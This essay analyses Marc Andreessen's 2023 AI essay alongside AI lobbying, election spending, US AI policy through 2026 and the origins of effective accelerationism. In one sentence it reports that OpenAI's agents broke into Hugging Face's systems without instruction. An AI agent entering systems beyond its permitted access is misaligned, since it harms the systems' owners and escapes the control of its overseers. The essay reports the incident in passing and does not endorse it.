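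On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. The agreement imposes nothing on start-ups, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) describes it as a commitment by the companies to regulate themselves.

Infobae also reports that OpenAI lobbied between July and September for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information, which is closer to what Andreessen warned about. The request has a legitimate purpose, since rivals might otherwise break the law by exchanging details of a dangerous failure, or by agreeing to slow down together as the employees' letter of July 2026 envisaged. But a cartel would also want this exemption. Whether the arrangement becomes a cartel would depend on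 what the companies may share and whether smaller firms can join. Yandle thought bootleggers watch this kind of detail most closely.

The AI laboratories now have the money to lobby. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's federal lobbying at $1.6 million in the first three months of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI's at $1 million. In their own filings for the third quarter, Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Meta spent far more, with $7.1 million in the first quarter alone.

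### The theory applied to a16z

Yandle wrote about companies that want more regulation, but his theory can also apply to companies that want less, since a company can profit from the absence of a rule. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds that the pattern is universal and applies it to deregulation as well, though the moral arguments that win vary by administration.

Andreessen Horowitz has a large financial interest in the absence of AI rules. The Revolving Door Project counts more than 142 AI companies in the firm's portfolio and says that about 40% of its new investment in 2026 has gone into AI. The portfolio includes the coding start-up Cursor and LM Arena, which ranks AI models, but also OpenAI and xAI. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta.

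According to press reports, a16z had bought OpenAI shares by April 2023, two months before Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". A cartel of approved AI companies would have included OpenAI and made those shares more valuable, so Andreessen was arguing against one of his own holdings when he attacked the idea, which counts in his favour. But a cartel would have shut out many more of his holdings, and he mentioned neither kind in the essay except to say that his firm was thrilled to back AI engineers.

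The firm's federal lobbying spending rose from $950,000 in 2023 to $1.8 million in 2024, according to The American Bazaar. In part of 2025 it spent $1.49 million, slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade association, while its rival Sequoia spent $120,000. The Revolving Door Project gives a total of $6.24 million for 2023 through 2025, which would put 2025 at about $3.5 million if the two sources count in the same way. In the first quarter of 2026 the firm spent $660,000, less than either Anthropic or OpenAI.

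The firm's election spending is much larger. In August 2025 it helped to start Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not co-ordinate with candidates. The committee wanted a single, light national law on AI in place of state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) named Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, among those behind its first $50 million. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the two a16z founders had given another $25 million.

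The total a16z gave to Leading the Future is harder to determine. The Revolving Door Project lists $50 million from the firm and $25 million from Andreessen personally, but these may overlap. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, citing a *New York Times* count, puts a16z's donations to all political committees at $115.5 million, including $47.5 million to the crypto committee Fairshake and $12 million to President Trump's committee. Subtracting these and a smaller Republican gift leaves about $55 million, so the firm probably gave Leading the Future closer to $50 million than $75 million.

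Brockman's alliance with Andreessen is awkward for the essay, because if the leading laboratories wanted heavy regulation to protect them, the president of OpenAI should not have been paying for a campaign against it. However, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he dropped a second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

### The money on the other side

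Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, gets much of its money from Anthropic. The company pledged $20 million in February 2026, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic does not allow its money to be spent on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic's restriction has less effect than it seems to, because paying for a group's other work leaves it with more money for campaigns.

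An established company is paying for the campaign to regulate AI, as Andreessen said would happen, and this is how bootleggers behave in Yandle's account. But the laws that Public First's candidates are known for do not keep small companies out, so they don't give the company the benefit that bootleggers seek.

The two networks backed opposing sides in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future's side had been advertising against him since the previous year, when Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported a first payment of $118,350. According to NDTV Profit, that side eventually spent $8 million, while Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost. More of the AI money in the race supported him than opposed him, although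 *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as buried by the technology industry's money.

Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future's network also put more than $4 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state rules on AI.

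Yandle might have expected Leading the Future to struggle, because it had bootleggers but hardly used its Baptists. It could have appealed to people who sincerely hope that AI will cure diseases, a hope Andreessen raises in his essay. The committee's advertisements instead talked about jobs and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Campaign money can help a candidate who already agrees with the donor, but in 2026 it did little to make the donor's opinion popular.

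The firm has had more success inside the government. Andreessen joined the president's council of science advisers in March 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, advised the White House on AI until June, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner there for more than 16 years, runs the federal personnel office. If an AI laboratory had placed so many former colleagues in the government, Andreessen would surely call it regulatory capture. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Bloomberg reported that a16z had helped influence the order. The Revolving Door Project repeats an unnamed former official's claim to Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist can veto any proposal on AI, but this is one person's word and may be exaggerated.

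### How much of the charge is true?

Andreessen was right that companies would use public concern about AI for their own purposes. Altman's licensing proposal would have suited OpenAI, the request to ban Chinese models would have removed free competitors, and Anthropic has spent heavily to promote rules it already follows. As an investor in start-ups, Andreessen had good reason to object to Altman's proposal in June 2023, before anyone knew what Congress would do.

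Andreessen's claim that the bootleggers win has held up much worse. No American government has created the licence he feared, and the laws that passed put their main duties on the largest developers and spare the small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly fought those duties or worked to lighten them, which suggests they expected the rules to cost them money. The "paid to be doomers" claim has the least support, because the people he linked to had nothing to sell.

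A later legislature could lower the thresholds, and a threshold set at a fixed number of calculations will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, though a revenue test protects small firms for longer. Congress may also write a federal law that replaces the state ones, and a16z, OpenAI and Anthropic will all lobby over its wording. Signs of a cartel would most likely appear in any exemption from antitrust law, in the rules on who may carry out the audits, and in what the audits cost.

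## What did the essay want governments to do about speech, crime and China?

Andreessen objected to rules that would protect large companies, but "Why AI Will Save the World" ends with a five-part plan that gives governments a substantial role in AI. He leads up to the plan by arguing that rules about what AI may say will never stop growing, that the law already covers criminals who use AI, and that the worst outcome would be a Chinese victory.

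### Rules about what AI may say

Andreessen jokingly sums up the fear of harmful AI output as the belief that if the murder robots don't get us, hate speech and misinformation will. He has sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008, and says the fights over social media showed him what to expect with AI. He accepts that every country bans some speech, and that almost every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a system exists for removing even the worst posts, officials and campaigners keep demanding that it remove more. He writes that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", and that the same will happen with AI.

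Social media in the United States has since gone the other way. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025 and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Twitter had already stopped policing false claims about Covid after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Andreessen allowed for exceptions and linked to Twitter and Substack, two companies a16z had invested in, but Meta, the largest social media company in the world, is now an exception too. It did take a new owner at Twitter and a new president to reverse the trend, but the reversal shows that the trend was not inevitable.

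Andreessen's claims about pressure from officials had more support. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to take down posts about Covid, including jokes. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had thrown out a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removal of their posts.

Alan Jacobs complained in his marginal notes that this part of the essay sets out to answer whether AI's output would damage society but never addresses it. He added that people can abuse any law, so the risk of abuse isn't enough reason to reject one. Andreessen accepts some restrictions himself, so he needs a way to tell good rules from bad ones, which the essay doesn't give.

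The essay is also wrong about where the term "AI alignment" came from. Andreessen writes that people worried about social harms took over the field of "AI safety" from people who feared extinction, and renamed it. But the people who feared extinction introduced the term. MIRI called its 2014 research programme "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", Eliezer Yudkowsky lectured on the alignment problem in 2016, and researchers who shared his fears opened a website called the Alignment Forum in 2018. Andreessen's link for the term goes to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause.

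He had noticed a real change in how people used the word "alignment," though. By 2022 AI companies were using it for the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid abuse, and OpenAI listed less toxic output as one of the benefits. The word now covered both stopping a chatbot from using slurs and stopping a machine from escaping human control. His question about whose values an AI should follow is a good one for the first task, where people disagree about politics. It matters less for the second, since people of any politics want an AI agent to stay out of other companies' computers.

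### Crimes that are already crimes

Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks banning it would be worse, because AI is mathematics and code, which, unlike scarce plutonium, anyone can learn from free courses and copy from open-source projects. He writes that stopping its spread would take something like a world government that watched every computer and seized graphics processors. He would rather governments enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He says hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already illegal, and that he doesn't know of any proposed misuse that isn't.

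When Andreessen wrote, the law had a well-known gap. People had been using AI to put women's faces into pornography since at least 2017, but no federal criminal law covered a fake nude picture of an adult, and legislators had written most state laws on intimate images with real photographs in mind. Congress filled the gap with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI.

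The essay allows for this, adding that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". But the act also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, so it regulates companies as well as the people who misuse their products. Digital rights groups warned that websites would take down lawful posts rather than check each complaint. Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Andreessen's warning about speech rules therefore applies to this law, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

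Andreessen's technical remedy would not have helped much either. He proposes countering fake videos with systems in which people prove who they are and cryptographic signatures mark real content. One of his links goes to Worldcoin, an identity project that Sam Altman co-founded and a16z had backed. Signatures could expose a forged speech by a politician, but a fake nude picture humiliates its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

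Existing law worked better in other cases. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

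Andreessen's plan relies on police and prosecutors, so it is harder to apply when nobody meant to commit a crime. American hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, so police and prosecutors would have trouble finding a culprit with the necessary intent. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence.

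Andreessen recognises that punishment comes too late for the worst crimes, so he wants AI used for defence. In January 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), that every threat AI poses has a corresponding defence somebody has to build. He said AI can help the people who protect networks as well as hackers, and that drones can be met with anti-drone defences. He admitted that a cynic would call this an arms race, but said countries need better defences anyway.

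Andreessen is probably right that AI helps defenders too, but an attacker often needs only one gap. Suppose a company runs 1,000 servers and repairs 99% of them the day a flaw becomes known. An AI that tries every server will find the other ten. The problem is worse in biology, because a new virus could spread for months before anybody had a vaccine. Governments don't rely on prosecution there. American laboratories, for example, need federal approval to hold anthrax.

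Defenders do better if they get the strongest tools before attackers do. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first limited access to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organisations. This approach is close to what Andreessen asked for, but it only works while the model is closed, because attackers and defenders would get an open-source model on the same day.

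His argument about surveillance is a good objection to a ban on all AI, but few of his opponents wanted one. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which companies train on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Andreessen conceded part of this in his Stratechery interview, where he compared the machinery for making advanced chips with the equipment for making a bomb. He said keeping China five years behind would be "fair enough" if it could be done, though he doubted it would work for long. A government that can try to restrict China's access to chips could also try to limit the largest training runs without watching every computer. It would still need inspectors and an agreement that China accepted, and it has neither.

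### "We win, they lose"

Andreessen calls a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk of AI". He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI solely as a tool of authoritarian population control and intends to spread it through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He proposes following President Reagan's Cold War slogan, "We win, they lose."

Andreessen's fear of how China would use AI has a basis. Chinese police have used face recognition to track Uyghurs, and since August 2023 China has required generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", the kind of state control over AI speech that he feared at home. But his claim that China views AI as a tool for authoritarian population control, "full stop", goes too far. Much of the 2017 national AI plan he links to is about factories, farming and medicine.

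The essay doesn't explain what winning would look like, beyond American and Western dominance "ultimately inside China itself". Andreessen sounded milder in conversation. He told Thompson that a16z had no broad stance against China, which was still a trading partner. Seven months later he told Cowen that he expected the world to be mainly bipolar for quite a while, and that he would like Europe to be a third pole.

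Reagan is also an odd model for someone who rejects negotiated limits. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that required both sides to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each inspect the other. People who want an international agreement on AI are asking for something similar.

### The plan and its conflicts

Andreessen proposes the following:

- Large AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, without a protected cartel.
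- Start-ups should have the same freedom, with neither favoured rivals nor government assistance.
- Open-source AI should spread freely and face no regulatory barriers whatsoever.
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence against the risks, and against wider problems such as disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- The private sector, scientists and governments should act "in concert" to make Western AI dominant.

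Thompson asked whether support for open-source AI conflicted with beating China. Andreessen answered that Chinese espionage was so good that China already got "nightly updates" from the American laboratories. A spy could, for example, join a contract cleaning company and plug a USB drive into a machine. On this view, secrecy deprives the West of the benefits of openness without any gain in return.

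The answer undermines the case for a race, however. If China always has the latest American models, the United States can't stay ahead in technology and can only hope to use it better. Laboratories that leak so badly would also need much tighter security, which the plan doesn't mention. Andreessen offered Thompson no evidence about the AI companies themselves, only China's long record of stealing American technology. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies, but the claim that China has nightly access to everything goes far beyond that evidence of theft.

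Andreessen gave Cowen a better argument, from computer security. Hiding a program's code leaves its flaws in place, while publishing it lets more people find and fix them. This has worked well for ordinary software, but nobody can read an AI model's trained numbers the way a programmer reads code. Users can also retrain an open model to drop its refusals.

Chinese companies then complicated the question by giving their models away. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the satellite with which the Soviet Union surprised the United States in 1957, but also praised it as a gift to the world. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so copying may partly explain R1's performance. Alibaba and Moonshot AI also released strong open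 models, and Chinese companies have kept doing so in 2026. In August 2025 Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, estimated that about 80% of the start-ups using open models were using Chinese ones.

Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's are the best reason for American open-source AI, because developers around the world will build on whichever free model is good enough. If the good ones are Chinese, developers will also adopt their makers' choices, including what a model won't discuss. But this argument supports American open models in particular. Andreessen asked for no barriers to any open-source AI, and a government that followed him could not keep DeepSeek out of American companies, which OpenAI wanted. The essay assumes that he can have both open models and victory over China, but he would have to decide which he cares about more.

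The plan's economics raise a similar problem. In the podcast about the essay, Andreessen and Casado discussed why the free market should decide the future of AI, yet the plan ends with a national effort. Jacobs suspected that Andreessen would welcome the government as long as it paid people like him. The suspicion is unkind, though a16z does invest in defence companies.

A government can buy from a market without harming competition. In the early 1960s the American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, and the industry that grew out of those orders was highly competitive. The danger comes when officials keep buying from the same few suppliers. Companies with large contracts and security clearances would then have an advantage over newcomers, and would start to resemble the "government-blessed" vendors Andreessen warned about. He opposes government assistance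 to start-ups but doesn't explain whether a contract counts as assistance.

### American policy since January 2025

The Trump administration's early policy closely resembled the essay's plan. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Andreessen had told Cowen that the order was fairly benign, though he disliked that it let about 15 agencies claim authority over AI. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance. It also encouraged open models built on American values, which is narrower than Andreessen's third point but avoids his difficulty with China.

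Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three orders that came with the AI Action Plan. They sped up the building of data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and told federal agencies to buy only language models that are accurate, objective and ideologically neutral. The last order fits Andreessen's politics, but it also has officials deciding what an acceptable model may say. It covers only what the government buys, so it falls well short of the censorship he described. Still, a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to satisfy whoever defines neutrality.

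The resemblance doesn't show that the essay caused the policy. Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, and Biden restricted chip sales to China in 2022, both before Andreessen wrote the essay. Andreessen has had access to the administration, but it could have reached the same policy without him.

The administration's policies have been much less free-market than the essay's. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and that December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Andreessen's plan would rule out the Intel stake if Intel were a start-up, but it sets no such limit for large companies. The chip sales could serve his hope of dominating China's market, or could help China catch up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that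 members of both parties are pressing for tighter export controls, partly because of allegations that a data centre company in Singapore helped supply restricted chips to China.

Congress has been harder to win over. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump's order against state AI laws also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Neither the order nor the federal proposals that followed were statutes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. Colorado did replace its broad AI law with a milder one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were suing over the original.

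By then the administration was moving towards a little more oversight. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes an order of 2 June 2026 that asked the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect information systems. This is close to Andreessen's fourth point. But the order also led to a voluntary scheme, described in Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), in which companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Andreessen's essay did not propose testing before release.

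The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September went further but was still voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Andreessen could probably accept all of that. He would like it less if it became law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

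CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Andreessen's plan has no equivalent, because he assumes the danger comes from bad people using AI.

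Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so the White House may have less influence over the next rules. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations, which would spare start-ups. As first written, it would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for audits, incident reports and openness about risks. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory safety rules on the most advanced models, but is unsure what a divided government can pass.

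## Did these essays prepare investors to take up effective accelerationism?

In 2023 several well-known technology investors, including Andreessen, added "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, to their Twitter profiles. The others seemed to want much the same things he had asked for in "Why AI Will Save the World". But e/acc began a year before that essay, and its founders held beliefs that he left out of the essay.

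### What the founders believed

A pseudonymous account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that many people were baffled and that Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, which e/acc's founders disliked. In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos, against his will, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

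The idea grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio service, during the pandemic. Jezos's co-founder, who calls himself bayeslord, remembered five or ten people taking part, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. He said so in a conversation with Andreessen in March 2023, which survives in an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). (Andreessen's Twitter name is pmarca.)

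The founders of effective accelerationism set out their doctrine on 10 July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from physics. Living things take in free energy, which is energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy, roughly energy too spread out to use. Citing the physicist Jeremy England, they claim that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter gets better at this. They treat evolution as one case of this tendency and intelligence as another, because clever creatures find resources faster.

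They then extend the argument to society. Companies and states, they argue, compete for resources like larger organisms, so capitalism is a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to the British philosopher Nick Land. They say people should help this process along, towards a limit they call the technocapital singularity.

The physics doesn't support so much. One theorem they rely on, due to Gavin Crooks, compares the chance of a change with the chance of its exact reverse:

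P(change) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy that the change produces and k is a constant. A change that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very hard to undo, but it doesn't follow that matter generally moves towards whatever produces the most. England's hypothesis that matter sometimes adapts in that direction is about systems with an outside supply of energy. Producing entropy also has no special connection with civilisation, since a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the living forest did.

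Even if e/acc's physics were correct, it would only describe what tends to happen, and people could still ask whether they wanted it. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

The founders' case against regulation is better. They rely on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the members of a population leave 0.8 offspring each and the other half leave 1.2, for an average of 1. The fitter kind makes up 60% of the next generation, and the average rises to 1.04. If every member had left exactly one, the average would have stayed at 1. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society should let people try many things at once, and that heavy regulation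 slows progress by making everyone do the same thing.

This is a reasonable argument for competition, as long as a failure eliminates only whoever failed. Jezos accepted in the March conversation that more variety brings bigger losses as well as bigger gains. People who fear advanced AI worry about a loss that would eliminate the rest of the population too.

The founders also have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and thinks that intelligence will have to move into something other than living bodies to spread to the stars. Yet they deny being indifferent to safety. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord, who considered alignment research valuable, complaining about tweets that said e/acc opposed it.

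E/acc has no membership list, so its size before June 2023 is hard to judge. Bayeslord said in March that the label had gone viral, but in the same conversation Amjad Masad, who runs the coding start-up Replit, said it was "still kind of a nerdy thing". According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, e/acc began to appeal to major technology figures in the summer of 2023. That September, The Irish Times (2023) still called it obscure.

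### How the essay differs from the doctrine

The founders' 2022 notes and their remarks in March 2023 overlap with Andreessen's June essay less than the shared enthusiasm suggests.

| | E/acc's founders | Andreessen's 2023 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for speed | Growth follows the "will of the universe" | AI will improve people's lives, and the West must beat China |
| Place of humans | One stage in the growth of intelligence | Owners and controllers of AI, which makes them more capable |
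| Regulation | Suppresses the variety that societies need to adapt | Mostly protects large companies, though existing laws should punish crimes |
| AI safety | Useful as engineering, dangerous as a reason for central control | Largely a cult, with bootleggers who profit from it |
| Utopia | A technocapital singularity, which people should hasten | A "material utopia" if machines ever did all the work |

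Andreessen and the founders agree about speed and about who is holding technology back, but they disagree about what AI is. Masad, who sided with the founders in March, said language models work because they are "untamable", since nobody writes their trained numbers by hand and nobody can control them. He found this amazing. Three months later Andreessen told his readers not to worry, because people control AI and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The founders, however, expect machines to become conscious once they are large and complex enough.

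An investor who accepted Andreessen's reason for staying calm should therefore have found many of e/acc's beliefs alarming or absurd. The essay could have prepared investors for e/acc's slogan, but it argued against some of the beliefs behind that slogan.

### Neither utopia nor doom?

In the June 2023 Stratechery interview, Andreessen contrasted his constrained vision and preference for small steps with movements that expect to remake society completely, such as communism and Nazism. He thought the alarm about AI belonged with these movements.

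Andreessen traced the alarm about AI to optimists who had taken from science fiction the idea of a singularity, when computers become smarter than all humans and nobody can predict what follows. Ray Kurzweil illustrated the idea with charts of exponential progress. In Andreessen's account, Nick Bostrom and his successors kept the idea of a total transformation but predicted catastrophe. Andreessen wanted neither version and asked, "How about we actually be practical instead?"

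On this account, e/acc belongs with the optimists he was rejecting, because its founders say they want to hasten a singularity. He had also complained that Bostrom's book looked billions of years ahead, while e/acc's founders reason about the fate of intelligence throughout the universe. In March, Bayeslord had called AI safety researchers' attempts to plan for thousands or millions of years "laughable", though his own movement claims to know which way the universe is heading.

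Thompson also doubted the label, but because Andreessen had high hopes for AI. Andreessen replied by talking of slouching towards utopia, and said his view was closer to that of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. On this view, the gains would come gradually and from many places.

Later that year, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis put the same criticism to Andreessen, saying that Andreessen was the one describing a techno-utopia. Andreessen again answered that people were "slouching towards utopia", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Brad DeLong's book about how more than a century of extraordinary growth failed to bring utopia. He added that he imagined a better world, not a perfect one.

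Andreessen's answer explains why he, like e/acc, distrusts planners. E/acc's founders argue that officials try to steer a system too complex for any model they could understand. His answer fits less well with his wish for companies to build at full speed.

### When Andreessen met the movement

Andreessen's known contact with e/acc's founders began at least three months before "Why AI Will Save the World". In a Twitter Space on 3 March 2023, he described himself as "an un-ironic accelerationist" and asked the founders whether that made him a full member. He said that most accelerationists, on the left or the right, wanted to speed things up until something broke. He wanted speed because, he said, growth had stagnated since the 1970s and a stagnant economy turns politics into a fight over shares. When he proposed to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible" and asked whether that was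 e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

Andreessen's definition leaves out thermodynamics and post-humanism, and Jezos accepted it immediately. Bayeslord said in the same conversation that the founders had kept their ideas vague, at first unintentionally, and that this had given critics less to attack. The vagueness also let an investor join without accepting the physics.

Several themes of the June essay came up that evening. Andreessen compared the people who wanted to plan AI's development to a priestly class, and saw "the communist impulse" in their plans. He said almost nobody had read Lenin's articles until Germany sent him back to Russia in 1917, and warned against governments backing such "scribblers". He also asked what might turn the argument about AI violent. He had been an obvious target for Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs, many of them sent by post, and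 Andreessen said he had not opened physical mail since. He thought somebody who really believed the world was ending would do anything to stop it. Almost four weeks later, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME calling for airstrikes, which Andreessen later cited as evidence for the same fear.

On 11 March the founders appeared on an episode of the podcast Moment of Zen, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Andreessen called the episode a gift and highly recommended it in a tweet (preserved in upcarta, 2023). Erik Torenberg, one of the hosts, became a partner at a16z two years later.

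Andreessen did not mention e/acc in the June essay. The Wikipedia entry *Effective accelerationism* refers to a Business Insider report from July that he had embraced the movement. By early September, The Irish Times had reported that the tag appeared on his profile and that of Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator. In October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen named Jezos a patron saint of techno-optimism. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman that November, Lichtenberg (2023) described Andreessen's posts as "I told you so" in the language of e/acc.

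### How the essays could have helped

The essays might have made e/acc attractive to investors in four ways, though e/acc already had most of what they offered.

The essays presented building as a moral duty. In 2020 Andreessen urged readers to ask one another what they were building, and in 2023 he called developing AI a moral obligation. E/acc's followers wrote in the same spirit. Asparouhova quotes an anonymous follower who tells readers to "just build", whether a family, a start-up or a spaceship. But in the 2020 essay Andreessen also challenged government to run better hospitals and build reactors, which fits badly with a movement that distrusts direction from above.

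The 2023 essay portrayed opponents of rapid development as cultists or as companies that wanted protection from competition. Jezos and his friends had been mocking AI safety and effective altruism since before they had a name for themselves, calling their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Andreessen added the economics of bootleggers and Baptists, which probably persuaded investors more than talk of entropy did.

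Andreessen also described the engineers who build AI as heroes. Jezos said he had wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes, because he thought large technology companies taught engineers to hate themselves. Andreessen had a similar concern about founders, and told Pethokoukis that critics were waging a "demoralization campaign" against people who try to build things.

"Why AI Will Save the World" probably made its most distinctive contribution through Andreessen's name. An investor who repeats an anonymous account's views on replacing biological life may have to explain himself to the pension funds whose money he manages. Quoting a founder of one of the largest venture firms is much safer, especially on medicine, schools and wages. Andreessen offered a respectable version of a movement whose founders were anonymous. It is plausible that this made investors more receptive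 to the movement, but the evidence would have to come from investors.

### What investors said

Investors' own statements provide little evidence that the essays prepared them to take up effective accelerationism (e/acc). *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reported that several dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with e/acc. Tan called Jezos "brother", and Elon Musk praised his memes. These remarks show friendliness towards Jezos, but not what persuaded anyone to support e/acc.

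Adding the e/acc tag is weak evidence of belief, because it takes no effort and many people treated the tag as a joke. Studio Dirt quotes one Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people" and another who asked Jezos to name ten varieties of e/acc.

Joe Lonsdale is a venture capitalist who had published a talk in which Andreessen made the optimistic case for AI, so the essay could plausibly have influenced him. But he gives different reasons for e/acc's appeal. He describes it as a counterforce to movements that oppose growth and fear technology, and as an antidote to science fiction, which he thinks inspired engineers fifty years ago but has since turned gloomy. These reasons are compatible with Andreessen's, but Lonsdale could have reached them without reading him.

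The investing newsletter post *It's Time To Build... But Build What?* makes the most direct claim about the essays, saying that many accelerationist ideas "can trace some roots" to the 2020 essay. Its writer believes in progress but asks what people should build, a question the 2020 essay left open. But the post appeared after the October manifesto, when the connection between Andreessen and e/acc was already obvious. It also describes where the ideas came from, not whether the essay converted anyone.

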